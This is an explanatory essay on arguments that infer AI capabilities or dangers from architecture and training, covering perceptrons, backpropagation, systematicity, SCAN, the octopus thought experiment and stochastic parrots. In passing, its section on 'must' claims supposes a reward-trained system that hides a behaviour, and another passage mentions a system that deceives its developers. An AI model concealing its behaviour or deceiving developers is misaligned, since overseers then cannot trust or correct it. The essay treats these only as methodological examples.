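# Arguments from Architecture to Behaviour in AI: What They Predicted and What Happened

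## How a claim about structure becomes a prediction about behaviour

An argument from structure is an inference from how people build or train an AI system to what that system can or will do. The premise may concern the architecture (the design of the network), the training objective (the score that training raises or lowers) or the learning algorithm (the procedure that adjusts the network to change that score). Researchers have argued this way since at least 1969, when the subject was the perceptron, an early kind of neural network. Some concluded that a system would never manage a certain task, others that it would become dangerous, and others that it was safe because it had no goals. Such arguments are appealing because people can inspect a design before they see what the system does, so a sound argument could warn of a danger, or rule one out, before an accident happens.

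In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that large language models produce writing by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", and that they "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". Kelsey Piper quotes both remarks to attack them in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026). The first remark describes how the models produce text, and the second sets a permanent limit on them. The second follows from the first only if we add a premise, roughly that no process of guessing words involves understanding, however good the guesses become. This premise is the linking assumption. It might be true, but it needs evidence beyond the fact that the models guess words.

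The claim that a word-guesser cannot understand is hard to test, but the argument makes a testable prediction if it concludes instead that a word-guesser cannot discover new mathematics. That prediction failed. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians using AI models to find and prove new results. The models still produced their text one piece at a time, so the argument described them correctly but was wrong to assume that a system that works this way cannot discover new mathematics.

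### How a language model works

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-4's software splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*), and GPT-3's treats 940 as one token but 941 as two. This inconsistency in splitting numbers partly explains why such models have struggled with long sums.

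Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out formally. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that also carries the token's position, and passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, combines information across positions. It computes a score for each pair of positions and converts the scores into weights that add up to one for each position. Leaving out a final rescaling, position *i* receives the sum over *j* of α(*i*, *j*) · *v*(*j*), where *v*(*j*) is the information from position *j* and α(*i*, *j*) is the weight on it. In a text-generating model, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The second part then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer,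 the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

One run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces probabilities for the next token. The model writes autoregressively, which means that software picks one token using those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Every pass uses the same number of layers, however hard the question is, but the model can use more passes by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which become input for what it writes next.

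Training sets the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes. They start random. In pretraining, the learning algorithm takes a passage from a huge collection of text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that token's probability. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. It is zero when *p* is one and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

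Pretraining produces a base model, which behaves quite unlike a chatbot. Piper gave the base version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the words "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with invented details about a president who had resigned. A far stronger base model would invent less, but it too would have learned to continue documents, where an answer does not always follow a question.

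Post-training makes a base model more useful. Developers train it on examples of instructions and good responses, and then usually apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. Here the network is the policy, the text so far is the situation, and the next token (or the whole response) is the action. A grader scores the result, and the algorithm uses that score, called the reward, to make high-scoring actions more probable in similar situations. The grader can be a second model. In the procedure that Millière and Buckner describe, people rank responses, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and training uses its scores as the reward. For mathematics and code, the grader can be a check for the right answer, a method that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, lists as reinforcement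 learning with verifiable rewards. After training, developers normally freeze the weights, though a deployed model can still adapt to what is in its input.

### Five levels that arguments confuse

A sentence such as "it is a next-token predictor" can refer to several different things. It helps to keep five of them apart.

| Level | In a language model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Give the next token a high probability; later, earn a high reward | How a network achieves this |
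| Functions the architecture can represent | Everything that some setting of the weights would compute | Which setting training reaches |
| Learning algorithm | Small adjustments to the weights, made on particular data | What the resulting network does with unfamiliar input |
| Trained network | The one setting of the weights that came out | What it can do with more steps or with help |
| Deployed system | The network with its written reasoning, tools, filters and checkers | What people use it for |

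Most disputes about "mere" word prediction confuse the training objective with the trained network. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares the mistake to treating people as reproduction machines because evolution selected for reproduction. Its best evidence is a study by the AI company Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is next-token prediction in the most literal sense. The researchers found that the network represents the character count along twisted curves in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating those curves. Nobody could have inferred this method from the objective alone. The finding shows that the objective doesn't fully determine how a network makes its predictions, but it leaves open whether such machinery ever amounts to understanding.

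"Next-token prediction" is also ambiguous because it names both a way of training a model and a way of producing text. A reader of Piper's article replied that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production and that later training only shifts the probabilities. This is correct as a description of how the models generate text. Piper was also correct that building a next-token predictor is only the first step of training, though the objective does not change immediately after that step. When developers train a model on example responses, it normally still learns to predict the next token of those examples, and only reinforcement learning replaces that objective with a reward. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) criticises the same confusion in the research literature, where critics blame failures interchangeably on next-token prediction in general and on a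 generator's inability to backtrack. The distinction matters because a fault in the objective calls for different training, while a fault in generation might go away once the model can write a draft and correct it.

Another gap lies between what an architecture can represent and what training finds. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) calls this gap substantial, and Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) measured some of it in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They worked out which tasks each of seven formal theories of transformers classes as easy or hard, then compared these predictions with the performance of small transformers they trained and of large pretrained models. Predictions that a task would be easy were much less reliable than predictions that it would be hard. A task is often classed as easy because a theorist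 constructed weights for it by hand, but training may never find those weights. In other cases, a task is classed as easy only because the theory doesn't rule it out.

Models with the same architecture can also behave very differently if their training differs. Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, have the same architecture and autoregressive loop as their predecessors, as *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out. They differ in their training. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits them with major advances in mathematics and coding. If an argument's only premise is the transformer design, its conclusion must be the same for both generations.

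A system's behaviour also depends on what developers put around the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with web access, content filters and other software. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, shows how much these additions can matter. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found it with Claude and released it in November 2026. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day. Even if the network makes a mistake on one line in a hundred, it can still produce a long, correct proof, because the checker rejects the bad lines and the model can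 try again.

The same proof shows why we must specify the level an argument applies to. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the result amazing but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and concludes that current AI could not have done it alone. His point about credit is fair, but it only concerns what the network can do unaided. Many predictions about the effects of AI are about what a mathematician, a network and a checker can do together.

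### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to every argument from structure, whether its conclusion is that AI is incapable, dangerous or safe.

1. Is the structural fact true?
2. Does it apply to the system in dispute?
3. What linking assumption leads from the fact to the behaviour?
4. What happened?

The structural claim is often true, and sometimes it is a theorem. Errors tend to arise when people apply it. Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories, all about a single forward pass, and note that a transformer can simulate any computation if it generates enough intermediate tokens. A real limit on a single pass may therefore tell us little about a model that writes ten thousand tokens before it answers.

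The linking assumption is the hardest part to identify because people seldom write it out. Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the version in which a low-level description of a system replaces evidence about its limits. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) raise an objection that is also a useful test of such arguments. The description "It is only multiplying matrices" fits every output a language model could give, so it can't be used to predict which outputs to expect, and critics apply it in retrospect to whatever the model has just done.

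One slogan can also cover several assumptions. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates seven claims people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot", a 2021 label for language models. They range from the claim that the models only track which tokens follow one another, which the essay considers refuted, to the claim that they lack some non-physical ingredient of thought, which no experiment could test. A critic whose claim is refuted can switch to another without noticing. Not everyone will accept the essay's verdicts, but the claims have to be separated before any of them can be judged.

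A prediction can come true even when the explanation behind it is wrong. Several theories class parity (deciding whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones) as hard for transformers, on the grounds that the architecture cannot express a solution. The transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained did fail at parity, but they could not even fit their training examples, which suggests that the obstacle was in learning. The theories' explanation was therefore probably wrong, and using it to predict performance on another task could easily lead to errors.

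### "Cannot", "must" and "tends to"

Arguments from structure also differ in how much they assert, and the evidence that would refute them differs accordingly.

A "cannot" claim is refuted by one clear success from a system it covers. No number of failures can prove it, since the next model may succeed. If the claim is a theorem, a success means instead that the model went beyond what the theorem covers, for instance by writing out its steps, or that the inputs were too short for the theorem to apply. Some "cannot" claims are observations about current systems, not claims about structure. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed tasks that most experts agreed AI could not perform, including mathematical problems that require novel insight. That observation was out of date within the year, but this did not refute any theory of neural networks.

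Some arguments claim that a structure must produce a behaviour, for example that a system trained on reward must end up pursuing reward. A single system that has the structure but lacks the behaviour would refute such a claim. Such a counterexample can be hard to establish in practice, because a defender can reply that the behaviour will appear once the system is more capable, or that the system is hiding it. That reply may be reasonable, but it changes the prediction, and the defender should then specify when the behaviour would appear and what would count as its absence.

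A single counterexample can't refute a claim that a structure "tends to" produce a behaviour. To test such a claim, researchers need to compare how often the behaviour occurs in systems with the structure and in similar systems without it. These claims attract less attention than the other two kinds and are the easiest to exaggerate. Researchers may show that a kind of training makes a behaviour somewhat more likely, and after a few retellings people describe the behaviour as inevitable.

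The ten arguments that follow are famous ones, not a random sample, so counting them can't give a failure rate for arguments from structure. An argument becomes famous because it is bold, because a prominent person made it, or because it failed in public, while an engineer's modest, correct inference gets little attention. Altabaa and colleagues come closer to a fair sample because they tested every theory on the same list of tasks. However, they chose tasks that some theory had already classed as easy or hard, and most of those are small formal puzzles, very different from the question of whether a system will deceive its developers. The famous cases can still show at which step an inference held or failed, because each has a documented prediction and a documented outcome.

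## What early neural networks were said to be unable to do, 1969 and 1988

In the late 1950s the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. The US Navy's research office funded it, a 1958 press release made it famous, and perhaps a hundred other groups later experimented with it. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert set out to prove what such a machine could and could not compute. They worked at MIT and favoured a rival approach to AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols. They thought most existing writing on perceptrons had no scientific value.

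A perceptron in their sense works in two stages. First, detectors each examine part of an image, which they called the retina, and output 1 or 0. The machine then multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights and the threshold but not the detectors.

### Exclusive-or, parity and connectedness

The simplest function that a single threshold unit cannot compute is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose the unit outputs 1 when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > θ, and 0 otherwise. To compute exclusive-or, it would have to satisfy four inequalities, one for each combination of inputs.

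| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. The first condition means θ is not negative, so 2θ is at least θ. Then *w*₁ + *w*₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training can't find any.

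Two layers are enough to compute exclusive-or. One unit fires when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0.5 (at least one input is on) and another when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1.5 (both are on). A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and fires if the result exceeds 0.5. Researchers knew about this kind of solution well before 1969. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes a 1961 review that says circuits with several layers can realise any function. But researchers lacked a good way to train the earlier layers.

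Exclusive-or is the two-point case of parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of points on the retina are black. A perceptron can compute exclusive-or if one of its detectors sees both points, so Minsky and Papert asked how much each detector needs to see. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of points that any of its detectors depends on, and the order of a task as the lowest order of any perceptron that computes it. Some tasks that look global have a low order. A figure is convex unless some point outside it lies between two points inside it, so a perceptron can test for convexity with detectors that each check three points.

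Parity on *n* points has order *n*, which means that some detector must be connected to every point on the retina. The proof uses the fact that rearranging the points never changes the parity. If a perceptron of order *k* computes parity, averaging it over all rearrangements therefore gives a perceptron that is still correct. Its weighted sum depends only on the number of black points, *m*, and is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. The right answer flips *n* times as *m* goes from 0 to *n*, so the polynomial must cross the threshold *n* times. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross it at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*.

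The order of connectedness (whether a figure is all in one piece) also grows with the size of the retina. On a grid of 100 by 100 points whose edges wrap around, a perceptron needs detectors that each cover many hundreds of points. Minsky and Papert's introductory proof concerns detectors that each cover only a small circle, and it uses the exclusive-or argument again. They take a long, disconnected figure that a change at either end would connect, but that changes at both ends would leave in two pieces. No detector covers both ends, so the effect of both changes on the total is the sum of their separate effects. Since each change alone pushes the total over the threshold, both together push it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

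These theorems still stand, and the dispute in 1969 was over whether they mattered. Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary serial computer solves both problems easily and needs very little memory for connectedness. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in a 1970 review that people also can't tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and that Rosenblatt was trying to imitate human perception. Bernard Widrow, who had built his own networks at Stanford, later told Olazaran that the proofs were "pretty much irrelevant" because his group was already studying more complicated machines.

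### The conjecture about more layers

Minsky and Papert discussed networks with more layers only briefly and proved no theorem about them. They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over to them, and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They allowed that someone might find a powerful learning theorem for such networks.

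Their pessimism had a basis. For a single layer, a theorem guarantees that training will eventually find correct weights if any exist. Nobody had such a guarantee for several layers, and training them was also hard in practice. The units of the time switched abruptly from 0 to 1, so a small change to a weight in an early layer usually made no difference to the output, and the trainer couldn't tell which weights had caused an error. The linking assumption was that this difficulty would last, which the proofs about single layers did not support.

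Many readers nevertheless took the book to show that neural networks in general were a dead end. Olazaran traces how this happened and corrects the popular story that the book alone ended research in the field. Widrow had already moved into signal processing, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had run out of money for its network project in 1966. Rosenblatt, who died in 1971, was still working on a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, but a former Navy funding officer recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before the book appeared.

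In 1981 Minsky claimed credit for ending research on perceptrons, telling an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on them and "our book put a stop to those". By 1988 networks were back in favour, and his co-author, Papert, blamed the book's readers. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert wrote that AI researchers had wanted universal verdicts, so they appropriated the book as proof that neural nets were universally bad, although more than half of it described things perceptrons could do. He also retold the standard history as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky were the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White. Both men had a reputation to protect by then, so their later statements are weak evidence of what they had intended. The hedge in the 1969 text is better evidence, and it shows that they knew they had not proved the wider claim.

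### Backpropagation

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the method that revived the field. They replaced the abrupt threshold with a smooth S-shaped function, so that every small change in a weight produced a small, calculable change in the output. For an output unit with output *o* and target *t*, the error signal is δ = *k* · *o*(1 − *o*)(*t* − *o*), where *k* sets the steepness of the curve. A hidden unit, which has no target of its own, gets its signal from the units it feeds:

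δ*ⱼ* = *k* · *oⱼ*(1 − *oⱼ*) · Σ δ*ₖ* *wₖⱼ*

Each weight then changes in proportion to the error signal of the unit it leads into, multiplied by the output of the unit it comes from. In 1962 Rosenblatt had described passing errors backwards and had used the name backpropagation, but he had no workable theory of it. Paul Werbos had developed an equivalent technique in the 1970s, but few people noticed.

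In "Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation", Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams responded directly to *Perceptrons*. They trained a network with four hidden units to compute parity on four inputs, and it got all 16 patterns right after seeing each one 2,825 times. They concluded that Minsky and Papert's pessimism had been "misplaced". They had no proof that their method would avoid getting stuck at wrong weights that no small change would improve, but this rarely happened in their simulations.

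Minsky and Papert replied in the expanded edition of 1988 that the 2,825 presentations of each of 16 patterns came to 45,200 trials, and that nobody could say whether this was a good or bad result. They considered backpropagation a form of hill-climbing, and said such methods had always worked on easy problems and done worse on large ones. They also predicted that multilayer networks would recognise connectedness no better than perceptrons did. When Olazaran asked about the original judgement, Minsky defended it by saying that "efficiently" had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s, whereas a million was now acceptable.

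Whether a million trials is too many depends on the price of computing, not on the network's structure. Millière and Buckner report that Google trained its PaLM 2 model, released in 2023, on 3.6 trillion tokens. The expectation that the method would work less well on larger problems was wrong in general, since nearly all of today's language models are deep networks trained with backpropagation. Minsky and Papert were closer to right about parity itself, which the small transformers in Altabaa and colleagues' experiments still failed to learn.

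### The argument from systematic thought

The revival brought a new structural objection from cognitive science, where researchers had begun to use networks as models of the mind, an approach called connectionism. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that such models could not explain why thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They saw the same pattern in language. A native speaker who can say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat can always say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, while someone who learned the language from a phrase book might know only the first sentence.

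Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that thoughts, like sentences, have parts. If the mind builds "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" from the same parts, and its operations respond to how those parts are arranged, then a mind that can think one can also think the other. They called this the Classical view. In the networks they criticized, one node stands for "A and B" and another for "A". The first comes to activate the second because the two occurred together in training, but it does not contain "A" as a part. Breaking "John loves the girl" into features doesn't solve the problem if the features are "John as the one who loves" and "John as the one who is loved", since a network can have either feature without the other.

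They accepted that a network could be trained to behave systematically. But a trainer could teach it only one of the sentences as easily as both, so systematic behaviour would be a lucky result of the training. Alternatively, the network could implement a Classical symbol system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program. Connectionism would then describe the mind's hardware and leave the theory of thinking unchanged. McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* (2009) presents this as a dilemma in which connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or fails to be an alternative to the Classical view.

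The systematicity argument was about human minds. It becomes a prediction about AI only with the large assumption that training will seldom supply what the architecture doesn't guarantee. A symbolic architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer can easily write a grammar that accepts "John" as a subject and "the girl" only as an object. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa made an objection of this kind in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003). Networks might become systematic with the right training, just as symbol systems do with the right rules.

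Paul Smolensky replied that networks can have structured representations of a different kind. In his example, the pattern of activity for "cup with coffee" breaks down into a pattern for the cup and a pattern for the coffee, but the coffee pattern varies with its context, so it isn't a symbol that the system can move around unchanged. His reply offered an alternative to representing each thought with a single node, but it did not show that ordinary training would produce such patterns, or that a network with them would have to be systematic.

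Later language technology offers examples for both sides. As Millière and Buckner explain, a program that represents a phrase by averaging the vectors of its words can't distinguish "a law book" from "a book law", which is the sort of failure Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. But the word vectors themselves contained learned structure. Subtracting the vector for "walked" from the vector for "walking" and adding the vector for "swam" gives a result close to "swimming", although nobody had programmed in a rule about tense.

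Fodor and Pylyshyn's second structural argument was about memory. A classical computer can gain memory without changing its program, but a network gains memory only by adding units, which alters what it computes. They concluded that networks "cannot, by their very nature, support an expandable memory", and so could not handle sentences of unlimited length even in principle. This argument applies only partly to language models. A model's chain of thought serves as extra memory while its weights stay the same, but the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

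### Testing networks on new combinations

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the dispute with an experiment in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in a tiny artificial language, each paired with a sequence of actions. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and longer commands combine such phrases with "and" or "after". They trained recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and were standard before transformers, and varied which commands they held back for the test.

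The best network got 99.8 per cent of commands right when tested on a random fifth held back from training. When the networks were trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested on longer ones, the best score fell to 20.8 per cent. The hardest test was the closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The networks were trained on "jump" as a single command, along with every command that did not contain it, and then had to follow commands such as "jump twice". The best network got 1.2 per cent of these right, though a person who knows "walk twice" would find them trivial.

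When Lake and Baroni repeated the last test with "turn left" in place of "jump", the best score was 90.3 per cent. This complicates the structural explanation, because the architecture was the same. The action of turning left also occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so it appeared in varied contexts during training. The experiment showed that these networks did not generalise systematically by default, but it also suggested that the outcome depended heavily on the training data.

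Later results on the same benchmark support that reading. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples that showed how to split a long SCAN command into short ones and solve them in order. The model then got at least 99 per cent right, even on the test with longer commands, compared with 16 per cent when the examples showed ordinary step-by-step reasoning. This is good evidence that a transformer can apply such a method reliably, but poor evidence that it would have found the method alone, because the researchers supplied it and the model may have come across SCAN in its training data.

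In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023), Lake and Baroni then tried to train the missing ability directly. They gave a standard transformer a long series of small puzzles, each with its own invented grammar. Words changed their meaning from one puzzle to the next, so memorising them was useless, and the network had to infer each new grammar from a few examples. Training a network to learn new tasks in this way is called meta-learning. On a test with nonsense words and coloured circles, 25 people gave the systematically correct answer 80.7 per cent of the time and the network 82.4 per cent. This similarity is partly by design, because the researchers had put typical human mistakes into the network's training answers.

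On SCAN, the same approach reduced errors to under 1 per cent on tests like the one with "jump". But it got every item wrong on the test with longer commands, and on sentence structures more complex than those it was trained on. The same architecture therefore learned one kind of systematic generalisation from training but not another.

Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found in *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (2025) that special training of this kind isn't always necessary. They trained plain multilayer networks on families of tasks built from a fixed set of components and tested them on new combinations. Increasing network size and data was enough for the networks to handle these, provided that the training tasks covered the possible combinations well. The tasks were artificial, but AI models have since written long computer-checked proofs, which combine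 familiar definitions and steps in new ways. The evidence no longer supports the general claim that neural networks cannot recombine what they know. It fits much better with the narrower claim that they do so less evenly than people and need far more examples.

### Can "mere implementation" be tested?

A defender of the 1988 argument can accept all of these successes by saying that training must have made the networks implement a symbol system, and can treat any failure on new combinations as confirmation that networks lack the right structure. No test result could refute the argument if it is defended this way. Some philosophers also define a language of thought so loosely that any network with systematic behaviour would count as having one.

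Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that a Classical machine need not store its rules explicitly, but that it does need explicit symbols for the rules to operate on, and that a word has to contribute roughly the same meaning to every expression that contains it. Researchers can check for such symbols inside a network that generalises well. They could look for a part of its activity that stands for "John" whether John loves or is loved, then replace that part with the one for "Mary" and see whether the network's answers change accordingly. If they do across many sentences, the network has something very like a Classical symbol. If the network is just as systematic but its pattern for "John" changes with the context, as Smolensky proposed, then the reply that it merely implements a Classical architecture is wrong about that network.

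The evidence so far is incomplete. Redhardt and colleagues found that when their networks generalised to new combinations, a linear readout could recover the task's components from the hidden activity. This suggests that the successful networks represented the components separately. But a network does not always use the information that a researcher can read out of it, so the finding is compatible with both Smolensky's account and the Classical one.

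Whether a network merely implements a symbol system hardly matters for predicting what AI systems can do. A network that learned to implement a symbol system would have all of that system's abilities without anyone having to program the system in. The implementation reply may save the Classical theory of the mind, but anyone who makes it has to accept that networks can acquire the abilities in question.

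## The claim that a next-word predictor cannot understand or discover

Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to how neural networks are wired. When networks that predict text began to do well on language tests, critics objected to the data they were trained on. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

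### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that a speaker can use *e* to communicate. Understanding *e* means recovering *i* from it. Text contains only expressions, so they conclude that a model can't learn the relation from any amount of text.

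Bender and Koller illustrate this claim with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and impersonates B. It can manage small talk, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that. A takes the reply as meaningful. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

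The story's claim about meaning is also a prediction about behaviour, because A could notice the last failure. Bender and Koller also tested GPT-2 on a simpler problem, asking it to continue "Three plus five equals". In four of five attempts it answered seven, six, ten and five, and in the other it gave no number. They wrote that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM".

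That prediction had already failed when they presented the paper in July 2020. Two months earlier, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had described GPT-3, which had learned only by next-token prediction, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. With some worked examples in its input, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in their test right, and 80.2 per cent of three-digit ones. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so memorised answers can't explain most of the successes. GPT-3 could certainly add three and five, though it had not mastered addition, since it got only about one five-digit sum in ten right.

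The octopus is also a poor stand-in for a model that has read much of the web. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) imagine that it had tapped the transatlantic internet cable for twenty years. It would have read a lot about bears and sticks and might well give useful advice, though it still couldn't recognise a bear. People who write about bears know something about them, so their text contains information about bears. Bender and Koller had already argued that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many responses, because people always have new things to say. That conclusion follows only if memorising is the only alternative to understanding meaning.

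Bender and Koller's exceptions narrow their argument too. They held that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub could not learn to run a program, because the code doesn't show what its programs output. Colleagues pointed out that GitHub also contains unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller agreed that a model could learn from these if its developers equipped it to interpret them, but counted the tests as partial grounding, a link to something beyond the text. But a next-token predictor needs no special equipment to use a unit test, since the expected output is more text to predict. The web is full of similar material, such as exercises with answers, so it's doubtful that any large language model has learned from form alone in their sense.

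### Parrots and impossible languages

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the argument its slogan. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. The paper mainly warns about the harm that fluent text can do when nobody is accountable for it, and this warning doesn't depend on what happens inside the model. One of its examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

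But they also wrote that a language model has no intention to communicate behind its text, no model of the world, and no model of what the reader is thinking. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through this passage line by line and points out that each claim needs a separate defence. Salvaggio takes "the world" to mean the world outside the text, so a network could model the patterns in its training data without refuting the claim. Salvaggio finds the claim about the reader hardest to accept, because developers use human ratings to fit a model's answers to an imagined reader.

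*The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023) went further and made claims about ability. Its authors argued that programs like ChatGPT describe and predict but do not explain. In their example, explaining why an apple falls requires saying what would have happened without gravity. They added that a program that only absorbs correlations can learn that the earth is flat as easily as that it is round, so its predictions "will always be superficial and dubious".

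They also predicted that such programs learn humanly impossible languages "with equal facility". An impossible language follows rules that no human language uses, such as placing a word by counting positions in the sentence. As Quanta Magazine explains in *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025), this complaint sounds contradictory at first, since it calls language models irrelevant to linguistics because they learn too well.

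Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the prediction in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained separate small GPT-2 networks from scratch on about 100 million words of English and on each of a dozen or so altered versions of that text. Some versions shuffled the words in each sentence, and others reversed part or all of the word order. The subtlest moved the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural to a position four words after the verb. The researchers tracked perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts new text, and found that the networks learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. Randomly shuffled text was the hardest to learn, while the version with the moved marker was only slightly harder than its normal counterpart.

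"Equal facility" was therefore wrong for these languages. The comparison with shuffled text is rather unfair, though, because random shuffling destroys information that any learner would need. The counting rule is a better test, and the gap on that test was small. Xiulin Yang and colleagues extended the work to 12 languages in *Anything Goes?* (2025). Their networks mostly learned a real language more easily than altered versions of it, but the results didn't cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones.

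The prediction also has less to do with understanding than the essay suggests. A network that learned every possible and impossible language equally well would be a poor theory of how children learn, but it could still be very good at English.

### What the training objective leaves open

Both the octopus and the parrot start from the training objective, so it helps to write it out. For a text of *T* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*_T, pretraining lowers the average of the −log *p* penalty, known as the cross-entropy loss

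*L*(θ) = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*_θ(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the network's weights and *p*_θ for its probabilities. In any one context, let *q* be the true distribution of next tokens. The expected loss is then *H*(*q*) + *D*(*q* ‖ *p*_θ). *H*(*q*) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they match.

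This formula depends on the weights only through the probabilities, so two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one looks up its answers in a table and the other calculates them. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that passes for a person by looking up prewritten replies. Millière and Buckner suggest treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis about language models and looking for evidence against it.

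A network could memorise all 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100. For numbers of up to ten digits there are 10²⁰ ways, too many to memorise, so a network that predicts such sums reliably needs a method that works on new cases. The loss rewards any method that gets the sums right, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one. We can use the objective to predict some kinds of error, but we can't infer from it whether a network has a model of the world.

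### Whether the Redescription Fallacy answers the octopus

The Redescription Fallacy is the mistake of treating a low-level description of a system as proof of its limits. Millière and Buckner point out that, by this reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it consists of hammers striking strings. They add that such an argument is valid if it comes with evidence that a system fitting the description can't have the capacity in question.

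In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) give a good answer to the claim that a model is "just" predicting words. They argue that a thing's function can change when people redesign it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers added colours and moulds. Similarly, they argue, a model that developers have further trained to answer questions is a question-answerer, even though it still produces one token at a time.

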